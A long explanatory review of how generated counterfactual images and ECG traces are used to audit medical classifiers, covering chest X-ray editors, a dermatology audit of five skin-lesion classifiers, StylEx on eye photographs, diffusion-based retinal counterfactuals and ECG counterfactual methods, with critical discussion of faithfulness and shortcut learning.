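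Two radiologists rated 40 of InstructX2X's edits on five-point scales. The edits averaged 3.59 for how natural and accurate the changes were, and the maps averaged 3.45 for how well they explained those changes. The radiologists did not use the images to judge a diagnostic prediction.

Images from either editor can be used to test a particular classifier, though neither editor explains one by itself. After PRISM removed the medical devices from an X-ray, Kumar and colleagues' classifier still reported them, probably because devices and effusions often occurred together in its training data. Traces left by the editing could also be responsible. Diffusion models can instead use the classifier while generating the image, as a later section describes for retinal scans.

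Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, using an editor that takes structured settings instead of text. One setting is the direction of the X-ray beam. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often image them from front to back, so a classifier may learn to treat that view as a sign of effusion. The researchers trained effusion classifiers on data with ten levels of this bias, then changed only the view setting and counted how often the effusion prediction changed.

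The prediction changed for 11% of images without the bias and 47% with the strongest bias. Ordinary accuracy testing would not have revealed the problem, because all ten classifiers performed reasonably well on real X-rays. The editor may have altered signs of effusion along with the view, which could explain some of the changed predictions, but probably not the steady rise as the bias increased.

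Xing and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for because they had created it. In a hospital, someone would have to suspect that the model was using the view as a shortcut before testing for it this way. Latent Shift does not require the user to choose a feature in advance, and its videos showed the port shrinking even though nobody had specified ports.

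## Dermatologists audit five skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues looked for shortcuts in skin-lesion classifiers without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They generated two versions of each lesion, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant, and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. They published the study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a longer account.

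The audit was meant to show how each classifier behaves across a whole collection of images. DeGrave cautions that further studies are needed to show whether the same images help a doctor check an individual prediction.

### Five classifiers and two collections of images

DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic network whose developers claimed "dermatologist-level" performance. ModelDerm 2018 is also academic, and a later version gained approval for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps for the public. The fifth classifier is a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. The winner combined 90 networks, which would have taken too much computing to audit, so the researchers retrained a version with three. The smaller version ranked melanomas above other lesions 96.6% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the winner.

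The researchers needed each network's weights because a generator learns from how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the image. For the two apps, they unpacked the Android installation files and rebuilt the networks in their own software. The audit omits some other prominent systems because their developers declined to share the weights.

All the images showed either melanomas or benign lesions that resemble them, such as moles. One collection had 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The other had 889 ordinary clinical photographs. The researchers also tested the classifiers on 282 photographs that covered more varied skin tones and were not in any classifier's training data. None of the five performed satisfactorily on these photographs.

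### Why two altered images are safer than one

DeGrave and colleagues used Progressive Exaggeration, the GAN with a dial from the cardiomegaly study. They trained ten generators, one for each pairing of classifier and image collection, and each took between a week and a month on one graphics card. They set the dial to 0.05 for the benign version of a lesion and 0.95 for the malignant version. In one example, Scanoma scored the original image 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. The benign version had a paler lesion and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin.

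Suppose a generator also removes fine hair from every image it produces. Someone comparing the original with the benign version would see a paler lesion, fewer spots and no hair, and might conclude that the classifier treats hair as a sign of melanoma. Comparing the two generated versions avoids this mistake because both lack hair. This works only for distortions that both versions share, so the error would remain if the generator removed hair only when it darkened a lesion.

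The pair has two other advantages. First, its scores are far apart, at 0.08 and 0.94. Scanoma had already scored the original at 0.82, so raising that to 0.94 might have produced little visible change. Second, experts can be blinded to which image is which because both are generated. If one were a real photograph, an expert might recognise it.

The disadvantage is that neither image is the patient's own. A pair shows which way an attribute shifts the classifier's output, but not where this patient's lesion lies between the two extremes.

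### Removing a reason for irrelevant changes

A pair of images doesn't help if the generator adds an irrelevant feature to only the malignant version. DeGrave and colleagues found that the original Progressive Exaggeration method could do this, and traced the problem to the discriminator, the network trained to tell real images from generated ones.

The original discriminator also checks whether an image matches its dial setting. If doctors often lay a ruler beside suspicious lesions, rulers might appear in 40% of the photographs a classifier scores above 0.9 and 5% of those it scores below 0.1, even if rulers don't affect its scores. With the dial near the top, an image with a ruler would look more like the real high-scoring photographs, so the discriminator would reward the generator for adding one. A dermatologist would then see a ruler in the malignant version and wrongly conclude that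 it affects the classifier's score. The contrast changes that radiology residents noticed in the cardiomegaly videos could have arisen this way.

In the new version, the discriminator assesses only whether an image could be a real skin photograph, without receiving the dial setting. Adding a ruler therefore helps the malignant version of an image no more than the benign one. Only the classifier loss now pushes the two versions in opposite directions, and the reconstruction loss discourages unnecessary changes.

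The team concludes that every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier, which is probably a little too strong. The discriminator still pushes the generator toward combinations that occur in real photographs. If dark lesions nearly always came with brown spots on the surrounding skin, the discriminator might label a darkened lesion without spots as fake, and the generator could add spots that don't affect the classifier's output.

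The researchers also changed the generator's design so that it kept fine details such as hair, and weakened the reconstruction loss until the differences were large enough to see.

### 960 pairs, two readers

Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the images:

1. The researchers discarded any pair whose two versions did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold.
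2. The dermatologists independently rejected images with visible faults, such as marks resembling water droplets. One rejection was enough to exclude an image.
3. A lesion stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 clinical photographs, and the researchers used 100 dermoscopic images to give a similar number.
4. For each pair, the dermatologists said which version looked more like melanoma, then recorded what differed and in which direction.

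The 192 lesions and five classifiers gave 960 pairs. A set of 20 took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent roughly 24 hours on the task. For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. The researchers then grouped these descriptions into a list for the dermatologists to choose from, but still let them add new terms.

Both dermatologists were co-authors, but they did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to be malignant, and the order was random.

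The researchers counted how often the dermatologists recorded each attribute. They classed it as a benign or malignant sign only if it was at least twice as common in one version as in the other. For example, if the dermatologists saw more hair in the benign version of 30 pairs and in the malignant version of 10, hair would count as a benign sign for that classifier. If the counts were 30 and 20, it would count as neither.

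### Pigment, hair and a pink tint

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier on both kinds of image, and the dermatologists recorded it in more than half the pairs. It made most classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, and dermatologists also treat it as a sign of melanoma. The background skin also affected predictions, but its effect often differed between classifiers.

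| Attribute | Version in which it was more prominent |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Malignant or benign, depending on the classifier |
| Hair | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical photographs |
| Net-like texture of the surrounding skin | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others |
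| Pink tint | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant in clinical photographs |

The dermatologists recorded the pink tint most often for the competition-style classifier, in 42% of dermoscopic pairs. These percentages are only a rough guide to how much an attribute matters, because a reader may miss a subtle change that has a large effect on a prediction. The two dermatologists usually agreed on an attribute's direction but not on how often it appeared.

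Some of the background attributes may carry real information. Brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can give a clue to where on the body a lesion is. A pink tint is harder to justify, because it could come from lighting or colour balance, as DeGrave says in *More than skin deep*, an article from his university department, the Allen School.

The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers about which version looked more like melanoma. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. ModelDerm, which was trained only on clinical photographs, had a negative kappa on dermoscopic images, so the dermatologists disagreed with it more often than chance would predict. For one melanoma that it missed, the malignant version had a lighter lesion, more redness and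 less hair. Dermatologists would not normally consider a lighter lesion more suspicious.

Scanoma matched the dermatologists' impressions most closely on both collections, although other classifiers detected melanoma more accurately.

### Recolouring 20,260 images

Even with blinded readers, a pink tint in one version might have come from the generator. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by changing the colour of real images. They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to CIELUV, a colour system that stores lightness in one number and tint in two others. They shifted the tint by a fixed amount in many directions, including pink, without changing the lightness. They then converted the images back and ran each classifier on them.

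The predictions shifted as expected from the pairs. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma rated them as more malignant. The largest average change across all classifiers and tints was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which would lower a score of 0.60 to 0.43. The researchers reached the same conclusions with two other methods of shifting the tint.

Recolouring real images gives stronger evidence of faithfulness than an expert's approval, because it involves neither the generator nor the dermatologists. If the generator had added the tint for reasons unrelated to the classifiers, recolouring would have had little effect on the predictions, as painting over pacemakers did in the cardiomegaly study. Either classifier's predictions could also have moved in the opposite direction from the one the generated images suggested. An expert's approval doesn't test how a classifier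 behaves, because an expert might have rejected the pink images, as with the eye make-up, even though at least two of the classifiers respond to the tint.

However, the experiment tests only one attribute, so DeGrave goes too far in treating it as confirmation of the attributes from the pairs in general. No reliable tool could add an irregular pigment network or skin texture without changing something else. Darkening only the lesion would be easier and would test the attribute that came first for every classifier.

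### Dark skin or dim light

Darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference in the clinical photographs. Sometimes the darker area formed a rim around the lesion, which in effect enlarged it. In other images it lay in shadow or covered the skin evenly. Even darkening could mean that the classifier rates dark skin as more suspicious, or that it responds to dim light or a camera setting. A generator learns only what photographs look like, so it can't separate causes that darken an image in the same way.

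Both explanations would be worrying. A classifier that responds directly to skin tone could give more false alarms for patients with dark skin. One that responds only to exposure might still give these patients different results, because manufacturers have often designed cameras to reproduce light skin well.

The researchers tried to settle the question by changing the brightness of the clinical photographs in three ways. Unlike in the tint experiments, the conclusions varied considerably with the method. The 2023 preprint had presented the darker skin as an insight into how classifiers come to perform worse on dark skin. DeGrave is more cautious and says that future studies would have to verify any link. One way would be to photograph the same patients under several lighting conditions, since their skin tone would stay the same.

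### Attributes that the audit could miss

The dermatologists could record only what they noticed and could put into words. Classifiers can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, a task eye specialists find hard, so a skin classifier may also use patterns doctors have no name for. Other dermatologists might have described the same pairs differently. Lang and colleagues had a panel of experts from several fields interpret eye photographs, as the next section describes.

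DeGrave suspects that the generators rarely change the size of a lesion, because similar networks are poor at making large changes of shape. The pairs might therefore not show whether a classifier relies heavily on size. The method also provides little information about rare features, such as stitches, or about attributes that matter only in combination.

Screening makes this problem worse. The 92 clinical photographs came from a collection of 889, and each had to satisfy two dermatologists and let all five generators move the prediction far enough. If one generator failed, possibly because the classifier relied on something the generator could not change, the lesion would drop out. The audit therefore describes the lesions that were easiest to alter.

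### Audits in 2025 and 2026

The most expensive part of the procedure was the dermatologists' time. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, let software group the differences instead. They used a diffusion model to alter images until a classifier of eight skin conditions changed its prediction. They encoded each original and its counterfactual, subtracted one latent code from the other and scaled the result to a length of one. Differences that point in similar directions form a cluster, and the cluster's average direction c can be added to the latent code z of a new image:

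z′ = z + α · c

The number α sets the strength of the change. One direction for melanoma gave lesions a darker, purplish centre. For the six directions in the main results, adding c raised the probability of the intended diagnosis in 70% to 85% of test images. This measure counts any increase, so it doesn't show how often the prediction changed. The method also goes back to comparing original images with altered ones, so it lacks the protection of an opposed pair.

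In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit gives the right answer when that answer is already known. They trained a diffusion model with seven controls, one for each feature on dermatologists' melanoma checklist. To audit a classifier, they turned one control from 0 to 1, kept the other settings the same and recorded the change in the classifier's log-odds.

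The researchers then trained classifiers to detect a single feature each, to test whether the audit would name that feature. Their first attempt failed. Clear blue-white veils are so rare that a classifier meant to detect them learned other features that tend to accompany them. The researchers next built training sets from pairs of images that differed in the chosen feature but matched on the other six. The audit identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers trained this way. When a second model supplied the labels, the audit was right for all 12 classifiers, which covered three features. A fourth feature had too few image pairs to test.

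The results for real melanoma classifiers support the 2023 audit. More pigmentation raised the predicted risk in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset and all six trained on another. For the 15, the average increase was 3.12 log-odds, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 72%. Changing only the overall colour also changed the predictions.

Rahman and colleagues also give two reasons for caution. The pigmentation control increased the measured blue-white veil more than it increased pigmentation, so even a clearly labeled control can change several things at once. They also audited 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which could not have learned what melanoma looks like. Eleven of these responded more to pigmentation than to the other three reliably controllable features, though only about a quarter as strongly as the real classifiers did. The 2023 audit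 had no such comparison. Darker pigmentation may have come first for all five of its classifiers partly because it is a large, conspicuous change that would alter almost any image classifier's output. Unlike in the 2023 audit, no dermatologist examined the 2026 images.

Generated images can also help with the question of skin tone. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Frolov and colleagues (2026) generate melanoma images with chosen characteristics to test whether public classifiers treat groups differently by sex, age or race. According to the paper's 2025 version, such a test is most reliable when the generator and the classifier learned from the same kind of data. Because the training data for Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are unpublished, nobody outside the companies could check whether those classifiers meet this condition.

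Newer classifiers are more accurate than the kind of network audited in 2023. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, reports accuracies of 56.7% for a first-generation network, 72.2% for a newer model called PanDerm and 74.2% for dermatologists with more than ten years of experience. A more accurate classifier may still rely on shortcuts. In the audit, the competition-style classifier was the most accurate of the five on clinical photographs, but its malignant versions had darker surrounding skin more often than those of the other four.

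## Generated eye photographs and retinal scans

Dermatologists who compare two versions of a mole know what melanoma usually looks like. But no specialist knows what to look for when a model predicts, for example, a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina or blood sugar control from a photograph of the outer eye. In these cases, an altered image could reveal a shortcut in the classifier or a sign that doctors have missed.

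Lang and colleagues looked for both in a study published in *eBioMedicine* in 2024, a year after the preprint. They examined eight classifiers. Three used photographs of the outer eye to predict cataract, poor blood sugar control and low haemoglobin. Three used fundus photographs, which show the retina at the back of the eye, to predict sex, smoking and high blood pressure. Two used chest X-rays to predict whether the image was abnormal and whether the patient was Black.

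StylEx changes one visual attribute at a time. Progressive Exaggeration simultaneously changes every attribute that affects the prediction, so the dermatologists in the skin audit had to separate the attributes by eye, and an obvious change could hide a subtle one.

### A generator that has to preserve the prediction

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, mostly with pictures of animals, faces and leaves. It combines an encoder with StyleGAN2 and trains them to copy images with the loss

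L_adv + 0.1 · L_rec + 0.1 · L_cls

L_adv is the usual GAN loss. L_rec measures how much the copy differs from the original, both pixel by pixel and in how it looks to people. L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for the original and the copy.

Suppose a classifier gives a 0.7 probability of low haemoglobin, partly because the small blood vessels on the white of the eye are faint. If the generator draws those vessels too clearly and the classifier's output falls to 0.2, L_cls is 0.58. If the output is 0.65, L_cls is 0.01. The generator also receives the classifier's output for the original image as an input.

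This training never asks the generator to change a prediction. The changes come from a search afterwards.

### Searching the style coordinates

StyleGAN2 builds each image from a list of numbers called style coordinates, of which there were 5,952 here. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048 because changing them tended to alter the image in coarse, unrealistic ways. They tested each of the others on 1,000 images, 500 from each class:

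1. Raise the coordinate by four standard deviations, rebuild the image and run the classifier. Then do the same with the coordinate lowered.
2. Count the images in each class whose prediction changed by more than 0.15.
3. Keep the coordinate if this happened in more than about 10% of the images in both classes, or more than about 20% in one class.
4. Discard it if raising and lowering it push the prediction in the same direction, which suggests that the altered images no longer resemble real ones.

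The researchers adjusted the percentages by hand for each classifier, aiming for about ten attributes.

Four standard deviations is a large change, since only about one image in 30,000 would lie that far above the average if a coordinate followed a bell curve. The altered images can therefore exaggerate an attribute beyond what clinicians would normally see, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that large changes may look unrealistic.

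A change can also pass the 0.15 threshold without flipping the classifier's decision, as when the output rises from 0.30 to 0.46. Many of these images are therefore not strict counterfactuals, and neither are some of Latent Shift's final frames. *Explaining in Style* describes a second search that adds the most influential coordinates one by one until the prediction flips, much as CoMTE does with measurements from another patient.

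The search left 42 attributes across the eight classifiers, and the experts had time to discuss only 15. A specialist in each field chose these partly for how clearly they showed up and how physiologically plausible they were. This favours attributes that make medical sense, so the share of known signs among the 15 is weak evidence of how sound the classifiers are.

### What the panel made of the attributes

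The panel for the eye photographs included two ophthalmologists, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists and an expert in how people use computers. A radiologist replaced the ophthalmologists for the X-rays. For each attribute, the panel saw five animated images with the predictions displayed. The clinicians first described what was changing, then the social scientists added their notes. Everyone reviewed these before meeting to discuss them.

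People from different backgrounds contributed different observations about the low-haemoglobin classifier. The engineers described one attribute as eye make-up. A clinician pointed out that women wear more make-up and have lower haemoglobin than men. The wider panel narrowed this to the thickness and density of black eyeliner, and the social scientists asked whether eyeliner would have the same effect on darker skin or in other colours.

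The table shows some of the attributes and any check that the researchers made on the panel's interpretation.

| Prediction | Attribute that raised it | Panel's interpretation | Check within the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes running towards the centre of the lens | Known sign of one type of cataract | – |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign | – |
| Smoking | Wider retinal veins | Known association | – |
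| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Make-up stands in for sex and age | Attribute also linked to predicted female sex |
| Poor blood sugar control | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Older patients with severe disease had left the dataset | Plots by age agreed |
| Poor blood sugar control | Paler eyelid margin | Possible disease of the eyelid glands | None |
| Abnormal X-ray | Darker image | Portable X-rays of sicker patients | None |
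| Black patient | Lower collarbones | Different mix of X-ray views | View differed by race |
| Male sex | More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Possible differences in short sight or pigmentation | None |

The cataract spokes are a useful control. Doctors look for them too, and a method that missed them would be hard to trust on less familiar predictions. The darker X-rays are probably a shortcut, like the beam direction in Xing and colleagues' experiment. (The study's results describe these images as overexposed, although its abstract calls them underexposed.)

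Experts can easily find a reasonable explanation for an attribute even when they have its effect backwards, as the clinicians did with the pale ring around the cornea. Such rings become more common with age. Before learning how the ring affected the prediction, the clinicians reasoned that a thicker ring meant an older patient, who would probably have worse blood sugar control. In fact, a thicker ring lowered the predicted risk of poor control. People who knew the dataset then suggested that its older patients were relatively healthy, because the photographs came from a diabetic eye screening programme that referred patients with serious eye disease elsewhere. This second explanation is better because the researchers compared it with the data.

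### Which explanations have been tested

The study's checks on the corneal ring and the collarbones examined the dataset rather than the classifier. Collarbones tend to appear higher in front-to-back X-rays, which made up 69% of Black patients' X-rays in the dataset and 76% of white patients'. This difference is consistent with the collarbone attribute, as Lang and colleagues also noted in a June 2024 article, which presented the findings as hypotheses for further research.

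Even so, the view can explain very little of the classifier's performance. Ranking the X-rays by view alone would place a Black patient's image above another patient's about 53% of the time, counting ties as half. The classifier did so 96% of the time.

The evidence on eyeliner is indirect. The haemoglobin classifier also predicted sex and age, so the researchers could see whether changing an attribute affected those predictions too. Eyeliner's link with predicted female sex supports the panel's explanation, but running the classifier on women alone would be a stronger test. If eyeliner matters only as a sign of sex, it should not help to identify low haemoglobin among women. Painting eyeliner onto real photographs would test whether the classifier responds to it outside generated images. DeGrave and colleagues' audit included a similar test with recoloured skin photographs, but this study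 did not.

The difference between men's and women's retinas is the most interesting candidate for a discovery, partly because the classifier was so accurate. Given one image from a man and one from a woman, it rated the man's as more likely to be male 94% of the time. Its prediction moved towards "male" when the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, became easier to see. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that the men and women in the dataset might differ in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation, both of which affect how visible these vessels are.

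Researchers can now test the pigmentation explanation. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* describes a program that measures the background colour of a fundus photograph, excluding the blood vessels and optic nerve. The program scored about 75,000 photographs from UK Biobank, the British health study that also supplied Lang and colleagues' fundus photographs. If the choroidal vessels were still more visible in men than in women with the same score, pigmentation would be a less likely explanation.

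*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites earlier work that measured other differences between the sexes in young adults. Women's photographs had more green and blue than men's and a more oval optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A simple statistical model that combined such measurements ranked people correctly by sex 78% of the time. These results make it plausible that a neural network uses real anatomical differences, but they don't test the attribute StylEx found.

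The paler eyelid margin is a weaker candidate. The blood sugar classifier ranked a patient with poor control above one without it only 70% of the time, below the roughly 80% the researchers had intended to require. All the patients in that dataset had diabetes, so a paler margin could at most help identify poor control, not diabetes itself.

Lang and colleagues say that StylEx is for people who study models and datasets, and may not reliably explain an individual prediction to a doctor. Their experts also could not describe some attributes. This may be unavoidable for a new sign, since nobody has a word for it yet, but an artefact of the generator could be just as hard to describe.

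### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

Ophthalmologists are more familiar with the signs of diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, so they can judge whether generated signs look right. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues used a diffusion model to add these signs to healthy fundus photographs and remove them from diseased ones (*Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, *PLOS Digital Health*, 2025). They did the same for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to produce a cross-section of the retina.

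The diffusion model works in 1,000 steps, but the method adds noise to a patient's photograph only up to the halfway point, so that the large structures survive. On the way back, it repeats these actions at every step:

1. Estimate the clean image hidden in the noise, because the classifier has never seen noisy images.
2. Run the classifier on that estimate and compute which change would most quickly raise the probability of the target class.
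3. Compute which change would most quickly increase the distance from the patient's original photograph.
4. Shift the next image towards the first direction and away from the second.

The researchers' 2023 preprint, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, gives the shift as

μ′ = μ + Σ · ‖μ‖ · (λ_c · g_c − λ_d · g_d)

Without a classifier, the diffusion model would draw the next image from a bell curve with mean μ and variance Σ. The guided method moves the mean to μ′. The directions from steps 2 and 3 are g_c and g_d, both scaled to a length of one so that the weights λ_c and λ_d have a similar effect for every patient. Multiplying by Σ changes the image most where the diffusion model's prediction is least certain.

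Each image took a little over a minute to generate.

### Why a robust classifier helps, and what it costs

An ordinary classifier does not guide image generation well. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used one to add retinopathy to photographs of healthy eyes, the lesions were hardly noticeable, because adversarial changes were enough to raise the classifier's output without adding features such as haemorrhages.

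The researchers therefore trained a second, robust classifier. During training, an algorithm looks for the small change to each image that most alters the classifier's output, and the loss penalises the change in output. The classifier learns to ignore patterns too faint to see, so raising its output usually requires a visible lesion. But robustness reduces accuracy. The average of the robust classifier's accuracy on healthy photographs and its accuracy on diseased ones was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier.

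To explain the more accurate, ordinary classifier, the researchers combined its directions with those of the robust one. The method uses a cone around the direction that most quickly raises the ordinary classifier's output, with every line on the cone's surface 30° from its centre. If the robust classifier's direction lies outside the cone, the method uses the nearest direction on the surface. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced this technique, notes that a direction inside such a cone always raises the ordinary classifier's output, at least for a small step. At 30°, the output still rises 87% as fast as along the centre.

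The counterfactuals can therefore be valid without being faithful. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a vast number of directions lie 30° from the ordinary classifier's gradient, and all of them raise its output equally fast at first. The robust classifier determines which of these directions the method follows, and so whether the reader sees a haemorrhage or something else.

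Tests on other kinds of image suggest that the robust classifier strongly influences the changes. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two classifiers' directions while the method generated 100 counterfactuals. The angle exceeded 60° almost 98% of the time, and the paper concludes that the changes can't be attributed to the explained classifier alone. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tried the method on a random classifier, whose directions are meaningless, and the robust classifier still produced meaningful changes through the cone.

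Ilanchezian and colleagues' own experiments support this. With a cone of 15° or less, which keeps the method closer to the classifier being explained, no signs of disease appeared in the healthy photographs. When the method was used to remove disease, however, lesions disappeared even with a narrow cone or with the ordinary classifier alone. The diffusion model may itself do much of the removal by covering small lesions with noise and then filling in ordinary retina.

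### How far the image may move

The weight λ_d limits how much of the patient's photograph can change. The researchers tried several values on 73 healthy and 100 diseased photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

| λ_d | Failed to change from healthy to diseased | Failed to change from diseased to healthy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4% | 27% | Small lesions added, traces of old ones left |
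| 0.5 | 1% | 14% | Slightly more change |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6% | More and sharper lesions added |
| 0.2 | not reported | not reported | Most old lesions gone, blood vessels altered |

They say they chose 0.5 partly by eye. Adding disease is easier than removing it because a few small spots are enough, whereas a healthy result requires removing every significant lesion. Even then, an image classified as healthy can contain traces of disease, because the classifier's healthy class includes mild retinopathy.

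The method also failed to produce advanced disease. A classifier that distinguished five stages gave the altered images a probability of at least 0.85 for the healthy, mild and moderate stages, but less than 0.25 for the two most severe. Only about 1% of the main training photographs showed those two stages. A doctor who asked what would make the classifier predict severe retinopathy would see an image with a few scattered haemorrhages, and the prediction would not change.

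### Picking the generated image out of three

In the realism test, participants saw two real images and one generated image of the same class and had to pick out the generated one. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The images disappeared after 20 seconds. Seven ophthalmologists with two to 14 years of experience and four AI researchers took part, though each result covers only six of the ophthalmologists. One of the ophthalmologists and two of the AI researchers were co-authors.

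Half of the 80 fundus questions used images from an older method, which edits images under the guidance of a robust classifier, without a diffusion model. All 80 OCT questions used the diffusion method.

| Generated images | Correctly picked out (chance: 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Fundus, diffusion method | 36.3% overall; healthy images easier to spot than diseased ones |
| Fundus, older method | 90.4% for ophthalmologists, 80.6% for AI researchers |
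| OCT, healthy | 66.7% for ophthalmologists, the highest of the four OCT classes |
| OCT, drusen (deposits under the retina) | Above chance for ophthalmologists |
| OCT, abnormal new blood vessels | Above chance for ophthalmologists |
| OCT, swelling from diabetes | Above chance for ophthalmologists, but the lowest of the four |

The fundus result is impressive, but the researchers' word "indistinguishable" is a little strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from 31.7% to 41.1%. If participants recognised some images and guessed the rest, a score of 41.1% would mean they recognised about 12% of the images. By the same calculation, the ophthalmologists recognised about half of the healthy OCT scans. The fundus photographs were also only 224 pixels across, much coarser than those used in an eye clinic, so flaws in fine detail may not have been visible.

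OCT scans were harder for the diffusion model because disease changes the shape of the retina. To make a diseased scan look healthy, the model replaced the fluid-filled cavities with convincing tissue but left the retina at the wrong thickness. It also drew drusen as overly regular waves. The AI researchers missed more of the generated scans than the ophthalmologists did, probably because they knew less about how these diseases look.

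### Realistic lesions and the classifier's reasons

The odd-one-out test measures how well the diffusion model imitates retinal images. Participants never saw the original photograph beside its altered version, and they didn't have to consider the classifier. A real photograph of another patient with retinopathy would pass the test, but it would explain nothing about the classifier's prediction for the original patient.

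In a second experiment, five ophthalmologists judged whether 40 images showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They were right for 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones (P = .6), so the generated lesions evidently looked like disease to most of them. But the researchers had chosen generated images that most participants in the first study mistook for real. The sample was also small, and the results are compatible with an accuracy as low as about 64% on the generated images.

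This experiment doesn't establish faithfulness either, because it compares the images with their intended labels. The robust classifier and the diffusion model could have produced recognisable lesions whatever the ordinary classifier relied on. If the ordinary classifier had learned to recognise the camera used in a clinic with many sick patients, the image might still show haemorrhages, and an ophthalmologist would have no reason to object.

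As a direct check, the researchers could retouch individual lesions in real photographs and run the ordinary classifier on the results. They could also randomise the classifier's weights, as Cohen and colleagues did with Latent Shift, and see whether the generated lesions stay the same. Ilanchezian and colleagues mention a newer diffusion method that needs no robust classifier, but say nobody had yet investigated it for medical images. They could not compare their images with StylEx's because they found the published code and model details insufficient.

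They also propose showing patients how their own retinas might look with good or poor blood sugar control. The method learned from labelled photographs, not from following patients over time, so the pictures are not forecasts. Realism could be a disadvantage here, because a patient who sees convincing haemorrhages in their own eye may well mistake the picture for a forecast.

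## Generated ECGs that raise or lower a prediction

Ophthalmologists had to judge the generated lesions by eye, but software can measure most of the signs in an ECG. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard recording lasts ten seconds and has 12 leads, each showing the activity from a different direction. Most of the relevant signs involve six parts of the trace.

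| Part | What it shows | High potassium | Low potassium | Atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | Activation of the atria, the upper chambers | Flatter | Taller | Absent |
| PR interval | Time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex | Longer | – | – |
| QRS complex | Activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers; R is its upward peak | Wider | – | – |
| ST segment | The stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave | – | Lower | – |
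| T wave | Recovery of the ventricles | Taller and more pointed | Flatter or inverted | – |
| RR interval | Time from one R peak to the next | – | – | Irregular |

*Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2024) used these signs to check GCX, a method that makes two altered versions of an ECG, one that raises a model's output and one that lowers it. The study applied GCX to eight models. Six estimate something that software can measure directly in one lead: the height of the P, R or T wave, the PR interval, the RR interval, or how much the RR interval varies. The seventh estimates blood potassium, and the eighth detects atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the atria quiver instead of contracting together.

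The data came from two public collections, one with 21,799 ECGs and the other with 238,262. About 7% of the ECGs in the first collection showed atrial fibrillation. In the second, 6% of the ECGs came from patients with high potassium and 7% from patients with low potassium.

GCX only requires the model's output to move in the intended direction, even if the diagnosis stays the same. Its ECG traces, like Latent Shift's frames, are therefore not always strict counterfactuals.

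### How the search changes a trace

Jang, Song and Jo (2025), in *CoFE*, describe a related tool from the same company and write out its search. Like GCX, it uses a StyleGAN2 generator, G, here trained on 300,000 ECGs. An encoder E learns to find the latent code from which G can best rebuild a given ECG. For a patient's ECG x, the search then works much as it does in REVISE:

1. Encode the ECG as w₀ = E(x).
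2. Generate an ECG from the current code, run the model f on it, and compute the cross-entropy between f(G(w)) and the target prediction.
3. Move the code a small step in the direction that reduces the cross-entropy: w_new = w − η · ∂CE/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then generate the final ECG.

The paper says that the generated ECG preserves the shape of the original, but the loss has no term for the distance between them. The resemblance depends on where the search starts and how far it goes. Suppose the log-odds of a diagnosis are 2a + 0.5b − 3, where a, b and c are latent numbers that all start at zero. The probability is then 0.05. Since c doesn't affect the output, its gradient is zero and it never changes. The search changes a four times as fast as b. When the probability reaches 0.5, a is 1.4 and b is 0.35. At 0.95, both have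 moved twice as far, and going further would still lower the cross-entropy.

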